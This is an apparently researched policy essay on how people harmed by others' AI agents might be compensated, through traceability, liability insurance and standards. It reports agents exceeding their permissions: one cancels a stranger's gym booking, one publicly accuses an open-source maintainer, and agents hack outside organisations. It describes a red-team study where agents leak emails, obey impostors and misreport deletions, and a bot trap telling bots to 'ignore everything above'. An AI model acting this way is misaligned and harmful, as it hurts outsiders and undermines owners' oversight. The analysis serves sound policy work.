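Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It told him it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place. This moved him up only to third and did not get him into the class, according to Fox News. He told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software checked whether a customer was allowed to book or join a waiting list for somebody else, but not whether they were allowed to cancel somebody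 else's booking. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the list.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent bumped someone from the class itself, but the more detailed reports agree that the person was on the waiting list. Fox News and The Next Web disagree about whether the cancellation came after Bird's question, as Fox reports, or before it. The order affects who is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature allowed, but that criticism is much weaker if the agent had already removed the stranger while testing what it could do. The story relies on Bird's account and his agent's messages, and the booking company has not publicly confirmed it.

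Bird had the agent write to the booking company about the flaw, but nobody appears to have told the stranger. He also wrote a blog post, which he has since deleted, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report. The story became widely known only when Australia's ABC News reported it on 10 August.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, responded a day later. ASD (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions, particularly those that might affect other users. It also advised businesses to scan their software for flaws and check who is using it. This puts part of the cost on the businesses that agents visit, which is reasonable here because the missing check was a basic mistake. But a small firm can't find every flaw before somebody's agent does.

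### Losses too small to claim

Suppose the stranger's place was worth $20. If ten million people used agents, and each agent did that much harm to a stranger once a year, outsiders would lose $200 million a year. Suppose each owner could prevent the harm by spending $5 worth of time a year approving any action that affects someone else. Together, owners would spend $50 million worth of time to save outsiders $200 million. But the owners would get none of that saving, so by the rule in the first section, each would take the precaution only if they expected more than a 25% chance of having to pay the $20. The real chance is close to zero, because a victim would spend more than $20 worth of time just working out whom to ask.

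These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often agents cause this kind of harm. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says billions of agents could soon be acting for people, but most people have never used one.

Courts can combine small claims when one company has overcharged a million customers, but that works less well when a million owners' agents have each harmed one stranger, through different websites and in different ways. The victims could instead sue a company whose model or software many of the agents share, but they would have to show that the company was at fault.

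### Maintainers, websites and moderators

Agents also take up strangers' time without breaking into anything. In February 2026 an agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. After a dispute with Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the project, the agent published a post accusing him of prejudice. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh's complaint that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software". The agent later apologised. Willison thought the agent could have acted alone, but noted that its owner could easily have told it to write the post. The agent's anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh.

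A few months earlier, agents in a project called AI Village had sent unwanted "acts of kindness" to well-known open-source developers. Nobody has published a cost for either episode. But if an agent messages a thousand people and each spends five minutes on it, they lose 83 hours in total, while the sender may have spent only a few dollars.

Website operators have published better figures, but mainly for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in April 2025 that bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

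Neither figure measures agents acting on users' requests. Cloudflare estimated in 2025 that visits prompted by such requests made up about 2% of AI crawling over the previous year, compared with 80% for training. The 2% share has probably grown since, and the estimate could easily miss agents that operate an ordinary browser, because they look like human visitors. These costs are evidence of what automated traffic can do to a website, but we can't yet say what share of them people's agents cause.

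Some community sites try to keep agents out at sign-up. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* includes an email about Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. The sender, which described itself as an AI agent, had read the sign-up forms of 477 sites. It found that 257 required a written application and that eight of those had traps for bots. The largest site's form included an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24 + 24. A human would skip this line, so anyone who answers "48" is probably a bot.

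Schneier did not verify the figures. Written applications also keep out human spammers, so the 257 sites aren't all reacting to agents. Whatever the reason, moderators have to read the applications, and every human who wants to join has to write one.

### An experiment with six agents

The best evidence of what agents do to people around their owners comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them misbehave. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They ran on isolated machines and had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, long-term memory and permission to run almost any command.

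In several cases, the people affected were not the agent's owner:

- A researcher who falsely claimed to be in a hurry got an agent to list 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, with their senders and subjects. It then gave him the text of nine of them.
- An agent named six researchers in a public post without asking them.
- A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" that he could edit. He later added a list of banned members, and the agent removed people from the Discord server when he asked it to enforce the bans.
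- A researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that a man with an invented name was planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on a social network for agents.

The last case shows how tracing can lead to the wrong person. The emails came from the account of an agent whose owner knew nothing about them. The impostor had ordered them after changing her display name to the owner's and opening a new private chat with the agent. When a researcher had tried the same trick in an existing chat, the agent detected that the account number didn't match. Finding the owner was still useful, because he could have prevented the emails by limiting what the agent could send.

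The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful owner would allow. The agents refused some requests, including one to forge an email's sender and one to change a bank account number in stored emails. Shapira and colleagues think part of the problem is that agents have no reliable model of whom they serve and whom their actions might affect. Agents tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent, and a stranger who isn't in the conversation has no chance to object.

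### What a signed request proves

The researchers knew whose agents they were dealing with, but a website's operator usually sees only an internet address and perhaps an account name. In the gym case, the agent was presumably logged in as Bird, so the booking company could probably have traced the cancellation to him. The stranger could not see the company's records, and the company had little reason to volunteer that its own software was at fault.

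An IETF working group has been developing Web Bot Auth, a way for agents and crawlers to identify themselves with digital signatures. A company creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. It then signs each request with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent this way in 2025.

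Suppose Maya uses an assistant from an imaginary company called Errand to book a table at a restaurant.

| Step | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Errand publishes its public key | Whoever controls Errand's website chose this key | Who owns Errand, or whether it could pay a claim |
| The agent sends a signed request, and the restaurant's site checks it | Someone with Errand's private key recently signed a request to this site | Which user the agent was working for |
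| The site accepts the booking | The site's own rules allowed it | That Maya asked for it |
| The restaurant complains, and Errand checks its records | Which account the agent was using | Whether Maya or an impostor gave the instruction |

The signature may not prove what the agent did. The 2025 drafts required it to cover the name of the website, but not the page or the contents of the request. A signature covering only the name would show that Errand's agent had contacted the restaurant, but not that it had cancelled another diner's table. The underlying technology lets a company sign those details too, which would make better evidence.

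Signing also works best for agents that a company runs. Someone like Bird, who runs free software himself, would have to publish his own key, and website operators who had never heard of him would learn little from it.

An identifier for each agent would help a company like Errand tell its agents apart, and a public registry could link the identifier to someone a victim can sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a national registry that would also list what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000. A website could check this list in a fraction of a second. But the list would protect people only if websites checked it, and the gym's software had failed to make a much simpler check.

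Activity logs can show what happened after the signature, provided the agent can't alter them. The agents in the experiment could edit their own memory and instructions, and one reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence, and a victim would want separate software to keep the record, ideally where the owner couldn't secretly delete it either.

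### Is finding the owner enough?

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's action and a responsible human "thin" identity. To show how hard this link can be to trace, they imagine a man who lets an agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection between the networks.

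Arbel and colleagues argue that finding the right human would not be enough. The owner might be abroad or have no money. The owner might also take every reasonable precaution and still fail to predict what the agent will do, because checking each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The law punishes an employee who commits a crime as well as, or instead of, the employer. Arbel and colleagues think it should likewise be able to penalise agents directly.

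For that, it would need "thick" identity, which means grouping copies and helpers by the goals they share. They compare this to identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money and be sued. Agents need money for computing, so those running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages and to be careful about which other agents they gave control to.

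The case for thin identity is strong, but the second step is less convincing. Owners who have to pay for an agent's accidents have a reason to choose a safer agent or use it less, even if they can't predict each accident. In the gym case, a rule that Bird must approve any cancellation would probably have been enough. It is also uncertain how well agents would respond to the threat of damages. The paper presents an online simulation in which AI models react to legal penalties, but that is a much easier test than a long task in which the agent may not notice that it is harming anyone.

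A-corps could also worsen the problem of defendants who can't pay, because an A-corp might own only $50. A stranger it harms, unlike a trading partner, can't refuse to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues would still let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Otherwise, the law would need to set a minimum amount of money or insurance for each A-corp.

### Who would choose to be traceable?

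Signing makes an operator easier to sue, so the operators who do the most harm have the most to lose from it. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance of recovering their losses from an operator who doesn't sign and a 30% chance from one who does. An operator whose agents do $1,000 of harm a year would expect to pay $280 more a year by signing, while a careful operator whose agents do $50 of harm would expect to pay $14 more. If websites gave signed agents better access, worth $100 a year to each operator, the careful one would sign and the harmful one would not. Websites could then reasonably be more suspicious of unsigned agents.

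Some agents may currently get no reward for disclosing that they are AIs. In another email that Schneier published, a self-described agent said that it always disclosed this and that websites blocked it just as they would a bot that didn't. Commenters doubted that the senders were autonomous, but a human operator would have the same incentive.

Arbel and colleagues expect that some businesses will want to know whom they are dealing with, but that this won't protect strangers, who never choose to deal with the agent. Some agents will also lie about their identity, and some businesses will prefer not to ask. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to carry credentials when they take significant actions, and businesses to check those credentials. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

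That would close some gaps, but it would also make potential victims pay for part of their own protection. A bank can afford to check credentials more easily than a gym or a volunteer-run forum. The paper suggests a version limited to high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare, which would spare small websites the cost but leave out most of the small harms described here.

Identification can also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If every request carried a permanent number for its user, websites could compare records and work out which clinics, newspapers and lawyers that person's agent had contacted. Arbel and colleagues reply that credentials could work like credit cards. A shop can check that a card is valid without learning everything the bank knows about the customer, and a court can order the bank to reveal more. This would limit what websites learn, though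 the issuer of the credentials might still hold a detailed record of the user's life. They also write that A-corps would "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", which is hard to reconcile with keeping owners' names private.

It adds that humans acting for themselves would face no new checks. But a website can exempt humans only if it can recognise them, and an agent using an ordinary browser looks much like a person. Some websites might therefore make everyone prove they are human.

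Requiring a court order to identify an agent's owner protects privacy, but it also leaves small harms uncompensated, because almost nobody will go to court to find out who owes them $20. Card companies handle a similar problem with chargebacks, which let a bank return a disputed payment without a lawsuit. Whoever issues an agent's credentials could pay small claims from the owner's deposit without giving the victim the owner's name. Checking each claim might cost more than $20, so the issuer might have to pay most claims automatically and cut off owners whose agents drew too many. The stranger at the gym would still have needed the booking company to tell them that somebody's agent had cancelled their place.

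## Liability insurance for AI agents

Victims who trace an agent to its owner may find that the owner has no money. Compulsory motor insurance deals with the same problem. The driver's insurer pays the person the driver hits, and it charges more to drivers who have caused accidents. Insurance for agents could likewise compensate outsiders and give deployers a reason to avoid harming them, but only if the policy covers outsiders' losses.

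### Whose losses the insurer pays

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses. In the Lisbon example, if the travel company's agent deleted the company's customer records, a first-party policy could pay to restore them. Third-party cover, or liability insurance, pays the people the policyholder harms when the policyholder is legally responsible. If the agent broke into the hotel's reservation system, third-party cover could pay the hotel's $100,000.

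An insurer that sells only first-party cover, which pays for the owner's own losses, loses nothing when the agent breaks into the hotel's systems. It has good reason to ask the owner for backups and a spending limit, but only an insurer that might have to pay the hotel has a direct reason to ask which outside systems the agent can reach.

A liability insurer pays only for successful claims, so it pays nothing if the hotel can't trace the agent. But insurance does remove one obstacle in the first section's example, where the defendant could pay only half of what it owed. If the insurer pays in full, the expected share of outsiders' losses that gets paid rises from 12.5% to 25%, above the 16% needed to make the control worth buying. However, the insurer now bears that cost, so the deployer has a reason to buy the control only if doing so lowers its premium.

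### When a discount covers the cost

The insurer assesses the risk, for example by asking what the agent can do without approval, and then sets a premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the likely cost of an incident by its probability and by how much the client uses the agent, then adjusting for safeguards, industry and the danger of many clients failing at once. The insurer can require some controls and offer discounts for others. It inspects the client, pays valid claims, and uses what it learns to improve its requirements.

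Suppose a deployer wants $5 million of liability cover and the insurer charges 1% of that, or $50,000 a year. This rate is plausible, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' professional liability policies. The insurer expects to spend half the premium, $25,000, on claims. A control that halved those claims would save the insurer $12,500. If it passed on the whole saving, the deployer would get a 25% discount, which is about the most that cyber insurers usually offer for excellent security.

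If the control costs $10,000 a year, the deployer saves $2,500 by using it. If it costs $20,000, the deployer would lose $7,500, so it leaves the control out. But if only a quarter of the harm to outsiders leads to a paid claim, the control prevents $50,000 of harm, far more than its $20,000 cost. The insurer can't profitably offer a bigger discount because it doesn't pay for the rest of the harm.

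The insurer could refuse to sell the policy without the control. That might work if the deployer's customers insist on proof of insurance. But a rival insurer could offer the original $50,000 policy without requiring the control, and the deployer would save $7,500 by switching.

Insurers have sometimes done much better than this. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled their records of past claims to develop safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices got discounts of 15% to 25%. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably helped. Insurers also benefited because patients' families know which hospital to sue, whereas people harmed by an AI agent often would not know whom to sue.

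### What can go wrong

Insurers have little data on losses caused by agents, and it goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They recommend testing each client's system instead of relying on old claims, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also proposes estimating losses from how agents behave. Testing should catch familiar mistakes, such as invented refund policies, but it is less likely to reveal that an agent will attack a company unconnected with its task, unless the tester looks for that.

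When many clients use the same model, one flaw can lead to claims from all of them at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. This is a realistic worry because three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use.

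Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the developer's model. This would help keep insurers solvent, but the hotel could then get nothing from the travel company's insurer if the model was at fault. Without detailed logs, it might also be impossible to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the travel company's settings.

Inspection is often weak. Many insurers rely on a yearly questionnaire, which clients may answer inaccurately, by mistake or on purpose, and a deployer can change its agent the day after completing it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this is only a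 hint that underwriters are too optimistic. Continuous monitoring may work better. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

Insurance may also make policyholders less careful, which economists call moral hazard. To limit this, insurers usually make the client pay part of each claim. If the deployer in the first section's example had to pay a fifth of each claim, and its premium were the same with or without the control, it would expect to bear only 5% of outsiders' losses, compared with 12.5% without insurance. Outsiders would be more likely to get their money, but the deployer would have less reason to avoid harming them. *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends tying liability to proof that the limits on an agent work, so that insurance doesn't become a substitute for care.

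An insurer can also cut its costs by making claims harder to win. Trout regards this as the worst way for insurance to fail, and cites research by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff. Their research describes cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about clients' security from coming out. The insurer saves money, but victims lose evidence and other companies can't learn from the mistake.

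### Conditions for regulation by insurance

In his 2025 paper, Trout examines when "regulation by insurance" works, meaning that insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. He argues that something must already be causing companies to take too little care, such as being unable to pay for a disaster, and that insurers must be willing and able to correct it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that led the 2026 report but did not fund his paper.

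He thinks insurers are most useful against rare disasters that harm outsiders. They have less to add when a product endangers its own customers, who can buy something else. Insurers also give more attention to a few large clients than to thousands of small ones. Specialist insurers, especially mutuals owned by their policyholders, do better than general ones. Clear and strict liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

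Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It has a weak effect at best on small, frequent pollution, and sometimes makes it worse.

Companies developing the most advanced AI meet many of these conditions. One of Trout's examples of a suitable risk is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Apart from the copying, this was a fairly good forecast of the attack on Hugging Face. But Trout concludes that insurers will not make developers much safer unless governments intervene.

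He would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would ban captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. He argues against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest developers would use captives.

Insurers might not sell such a policy. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit even for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and thinks that probably no one would sell much more than $500 million. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. The mutual or the pool would probably have a monopoly, which would let it keep the benefits of its own safety research.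 However, Trout acknowledges that under a negligence rule a monopoly insurer might resist research that raised the standard of care, because its clients would then lose more lawsuits.

### Compulsory cover and bonds

Trout's plan would not help the Lisbon hotel, whose loss is far too small. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, takes a broader approach that might help. It proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, strict liability for some of the harms, and extra damages to deter disasters too large to insure. Some of the co-authors work for a Japanese insurance group, which could gain from compulsory insurance.

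Compulsory AI cover has been compared to motor insurance, which guarantees victims a minimum level of protection. Voluntary insurance can't guarantee this, because the deployers least able to pay damages have the least reason to buy it. Motor insurance also depends on number plates to trace vehicles, and most agents have no equivalent. Compulsory cover would help third parties much more if deployers also had to make their agents traceable.

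I think broad compulsory cover is easier to justify as a way to compensate victims than as a way to prevent harm. An insurer with 100,000 small clients won't inspect each one closely, but it can still compensate a hotel that a client's agent harms.

Deployers could instead post a bond, which they would lose if their agent caused harm. This avoids moral hazard because the money is their own. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes a bond in a theoretical scheme that lets the people an agent affects decide whether it may keep running. The deployer's liability is capped as long as it follows the rules. The scheme is meant for agents that affect a definable group of people and do only reversible harm, so it is a poor fit for an agent that might break into any server on the internet. The cap could also leave victims to bear the rest of a large loss.

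Bonds also tie up a lot of money. A deployer that posts $5 million and could earn 8% on it elsewhere gives up $400,000 a year, eight times the premium in the earlier example. A small bond makes more sense for small harms. A $1,000 deposit would pay for 50 lost places on a gym waiting list at $20 each.

### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Insurers have sold cyber policies for decades, so their record is the closest test of whether they can make computer systems safer. They now commonly require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity as well as a password. Trout and colleagues think earlier and wider use of this control might have reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

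Some evidence suggests that good insurers reduce losses. In 2019, the worst-performing 25% of large American cyber insurers paid out a share of their premiums 53 percentage points higher than the best-performing 25% did. The gap widened to 74 points during the ransomware surge in 2020. In Germany, a survey found that insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy.

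Neither result shows that insurers improved anyone's security. The best insurers may have chosen safer clients, charged more or excluded more losses, and businesses that buy insurance may already be more careful. Trout and colleagues admit that scholars are generally sceptical, partly because insurance that pays ransoms can encourage criminals to demand them.

There is even less evidence about whether insurance protects outsiders. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), the largest part of a cyber claim is commonly the client's own lost business. Insurers therefore have much more reason to keep ransomware out of a client's network than to stop that network from sending forged traffic to strangers.

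### The market in late 2026

Most insurance policies used to contain nothing about AI, so they could cover harm by agents that the insurer had not planned or charged for. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still in such policies. That was already changing. In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, had introduced an optional AI exclusion for general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to other people.

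The exclusion, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the definition includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as computer code, so it takes in most agents. He expects disputes over how far the exclusion reaches. If an AI agent in a warehouse writes bad instructions and a worker who follows them drops a crate on a visitor, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

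W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed AI exclusions, and American regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by July. Approval lets insurers use an exclusion but doesn't show how many clients' policies contain one. By November, Lucas (2026) had reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most clients hadn't checked their policies for them.

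These exclusions matter to outsiders because they remove third-party cover. They would matter less to the hotel, since general liability policies mostly cover physical damage and bodily injury rather than the cost of a break-in.

Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal. But many cyber policies pay only after a security event such as unauthorised access, so they may not cover a loss that an agent causes while using access its owner gave it. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses caused by a single model failing across many clients.

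A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. These typically cover invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to the client's reputation. Much of this cover is for the client or its customers, though copyright owners are often outsiders, as are some of the people whose data might leak. The limits go up to $50 million. An agent that did $100,000 of damage at each of 1,000 hotels would cause $100 million in losses, twice the highest limit.

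How a policy defines an incident could matter as much as its limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 million per incident. If the 1,000 break-ins count as separate incidents, the hotels could share the full $50 million, or $50,000 each. If they count as one incident because the same flaw caused them all, each hotel gets $1,000.

Some newer companies want to control agents directly. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor a client's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. That would solve much of the inspection problem, but Harbor had just raised only $10 million, so it could not pay for a large disaster by itself.

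Trout and colleagues list controls that insurers should ask about, which may be more than current policies require. Most protect the client at least as much as outsiders:

| Control | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|
| Ability to undo the agent's changes | Client |
| Tests for invented answers | Client and its customers |
| Limits on access to data and tools | Client, and outsiders if the limits cover other people's systems |
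| Limits on the number of requests | Outsiders, if the limits apply to requests the agent sends |
| Human approval of important actions | Client, and outsiders if the approver considers them |
| Activity logs | Client, and outsiders who can obtain them |

They also recommend asking whether the client's staff know the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, use private data, and either communicate with the outside world or make important internal changes. The rule makes it harder for an attacker to trick the agent into leaking the client's secrets. But an agent with no access to private data can read public web pages and send requests to other sites without breaking the rule, and those requests could still overload a clinic's booking page.

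## Standards for agents and whom they protect

An insurer or a large customer can require a control only if both sides know what it means and how to check it. Standards are supposed to establish both. Governments and private certifiers have been writing standards for agents since 2025, mostly with deployers in mind. A deployer has little reason to ask for a rule that protects someone else's booking page.

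### Eight controls and their beneficiaries

In this table, "owner" means whoever runs or uses the agent.

| Control | Who mainly benefits | Who pays | Can an outsider verify it? | Does one purchase protect both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of purchases | Owner | Developer to build it, user in time | No | Only if approval also covers actions that affect other people |
| Data-leak prevention | Owner, and anyone whose data the agent holds | Deployer | No, until there is a leak | Yes, where the data is about outsiders |
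| Limits on outside connections | Outsiders, and the owner if the limits stop leaks | Deployer, in set-up and lost usefulness | Only through an audit | Often |
| Rate limits on requests sent | Outsiders | Deployer, in slower work | Partly, since a website sees only its own traffic | Partly, since fewer requests can cut the owner's bills |
| Refusal to attack others' systems | Outsiders | Developer, in training and lost customers | Partly, by testing the model | Partly, since the owner avoids lawsuits |
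| Activity logs | Both | Deployer | No, unless the owner or a court releases them | Yes, if outsiders can obtain them |
| Contact for complaints | Outsiders | Deployer or developer, in staff time | Yes, by sending a message | A little, since complaints reveal faults |
| Remote stop | Both | Developer to build it, deployer in interrupted work | No | Yes, if someone uses it when a stranger complains |

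Limits on an agent's outside connections are the best candidate for protecting both its owner and third parties. A company may give its agent a list of approved websites so that the agent can't send company secrets anywhere else. The same list keeps the agent off strangers' servers at no extra cost. But if the company blocks only uploads and lets the agent read any page, its secrets are safer while the agent can still swamp a clinic's website with requests.

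Only the contact for complaints is easy to check from outside. Most of the other controls are as hard for outsiders to verify as whether a network has filters. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it refuses to attack a website, but a test can't cover every situation, and a deployer may have changed the model's instructions.

A contact is much more useful if the person who answers can stop the agent. Suppose an agent starts sending a clinic 50 requests a second at midnight, and its owner wakes up eight hours later. The clinic would receive 1.44 million requests by then, or 180,000 if a complaint got the agent stopped within an hour. A limit of one request a second would reduce the eight-hour total to 28,800 without anyone having to respond. The limit wouldn't help the person who lost a place on the gym waiting list, since that took a single request, but a complaint might have got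 the place back.

### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The aim is for agents to "function securely on behalf of" their users and for businesses to adopt them with confidence. The announcement doesn't mention people whom a working agent might harm, though they would benefit from better ways to identify agents.

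NIST also plans sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government business, reports that they are meant to help organisations manage the cyber risks of developing and using AI. NIST will draw on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which already has an optional control for detecting and blocking outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems. That is close to what the clinic needs, but NIST left it out of the three baselines that US agencies start from when choosing controls. Including it in the sets for agents would be an easy improvement.

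NIST's work on agents does not bind private companies by itself. It could gain force later if government buyers or regulators adopt it. California similarly lets device makers satisfy its security law with a label that follows NIST's criteria.

In January 2026, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that want to deploy agents. The framework holds that humans must remain accountable, but accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale. Its measures include limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, which can protect outsiders as well as the deployer. These measures are recommendations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

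The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. Several match controls in the table, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and being able to interrupt it. Another is that agents should have a traceable identity. None specifically covers handling complaints from strangers.

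IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a separate discussion paper, deals directly with third parties. It reports the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, who considered a computer-using agent that departed from its instructions and caused strangers to lose money. Most thought that existing law, such as contract and negligence, could handle many cases involving agents. They also expected claimants to have serious trouble proving what had happened, because the systems are complex and many companies help build them.

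The group pointed out that people outside a contract generally can't enforce it. If the travel company in the Lisbon example made its developer promise that the agent would never break into anything, the hotel couldn't normally sue on that promise. Singapore law lets the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, but they would be choosing to expose themselves to lawsuits.

The group did not settle who should pay when everyone took proper precautions and the agent still did something unforeseeable. In the first section's example, that harm is the $300 of expected harm left after the buyer installed the control. Strict liability would spare outsiders a long argument over fault, but some members worried that it could have no clear limits and make other people less careful. The paper makes no policy recommendations and does not cover insurance.

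### A certificate for business customers

AIUC-1 is a voluntary certificate for agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance firm that employs Trout. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas. BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operations for the scheme, which also includes tests designed to make the agent misbehave. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the certificate's intended role to that of SOC 2, an audit report that business customers often ask for before trusting a supplier with their data.

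Most of the scheme concerns the company that buys the agent and that company's customers. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, all seven requirements on data and privacy are mandatory. They include preventing one customer's data from reaching another and keeping personal information out of the agent's answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists the other areas as security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society area includes safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks, and these safeguards would mainly protect outsiders.

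As with the camera label, a customer that wants the certificate for its own protection also makes the supplier meet the requirements on cyberattacks. But how much this protects outsiders depends on how demanding those requirements are, and customers have little reason to complain if they are easy to pass.

Zeltser cautions that the certificate's weight will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it. The company behind it is a venture-backed start-up, so it needs suppliers to take part. If the company insures the agents it certifies, it also has a reason to be strict, but only about harm that leads to claims.

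### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further because some of its requirements are binding. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

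A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from a model's advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, rights or society. The duty therefore clearly covers people who never use the model, but it is less clear that it would help with small harms. One break-in at a Lisbon hotel is not a systemic risk, though a flaw that led thousands of agents to break into hotels might be.

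A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that follow its safety and security chapter examine four kinds of risk, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Signatories can use it as an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

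These duties apply to the company that develops the model and generally not to the travel company that builds an agent on it, even though the travel company decides which websites the agent can visit. The Act separately requires developers of systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. That would have helped the open-source maintainers who received messages from agents, but it doesn't limit how many messages an agent may send. Before the enforcement powers began, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

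### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers within weeks. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked selected but unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an inquiry into agents that had hacked outside organisations, covering the Hugging Face attack and three cases Anthropic had found in its own records.

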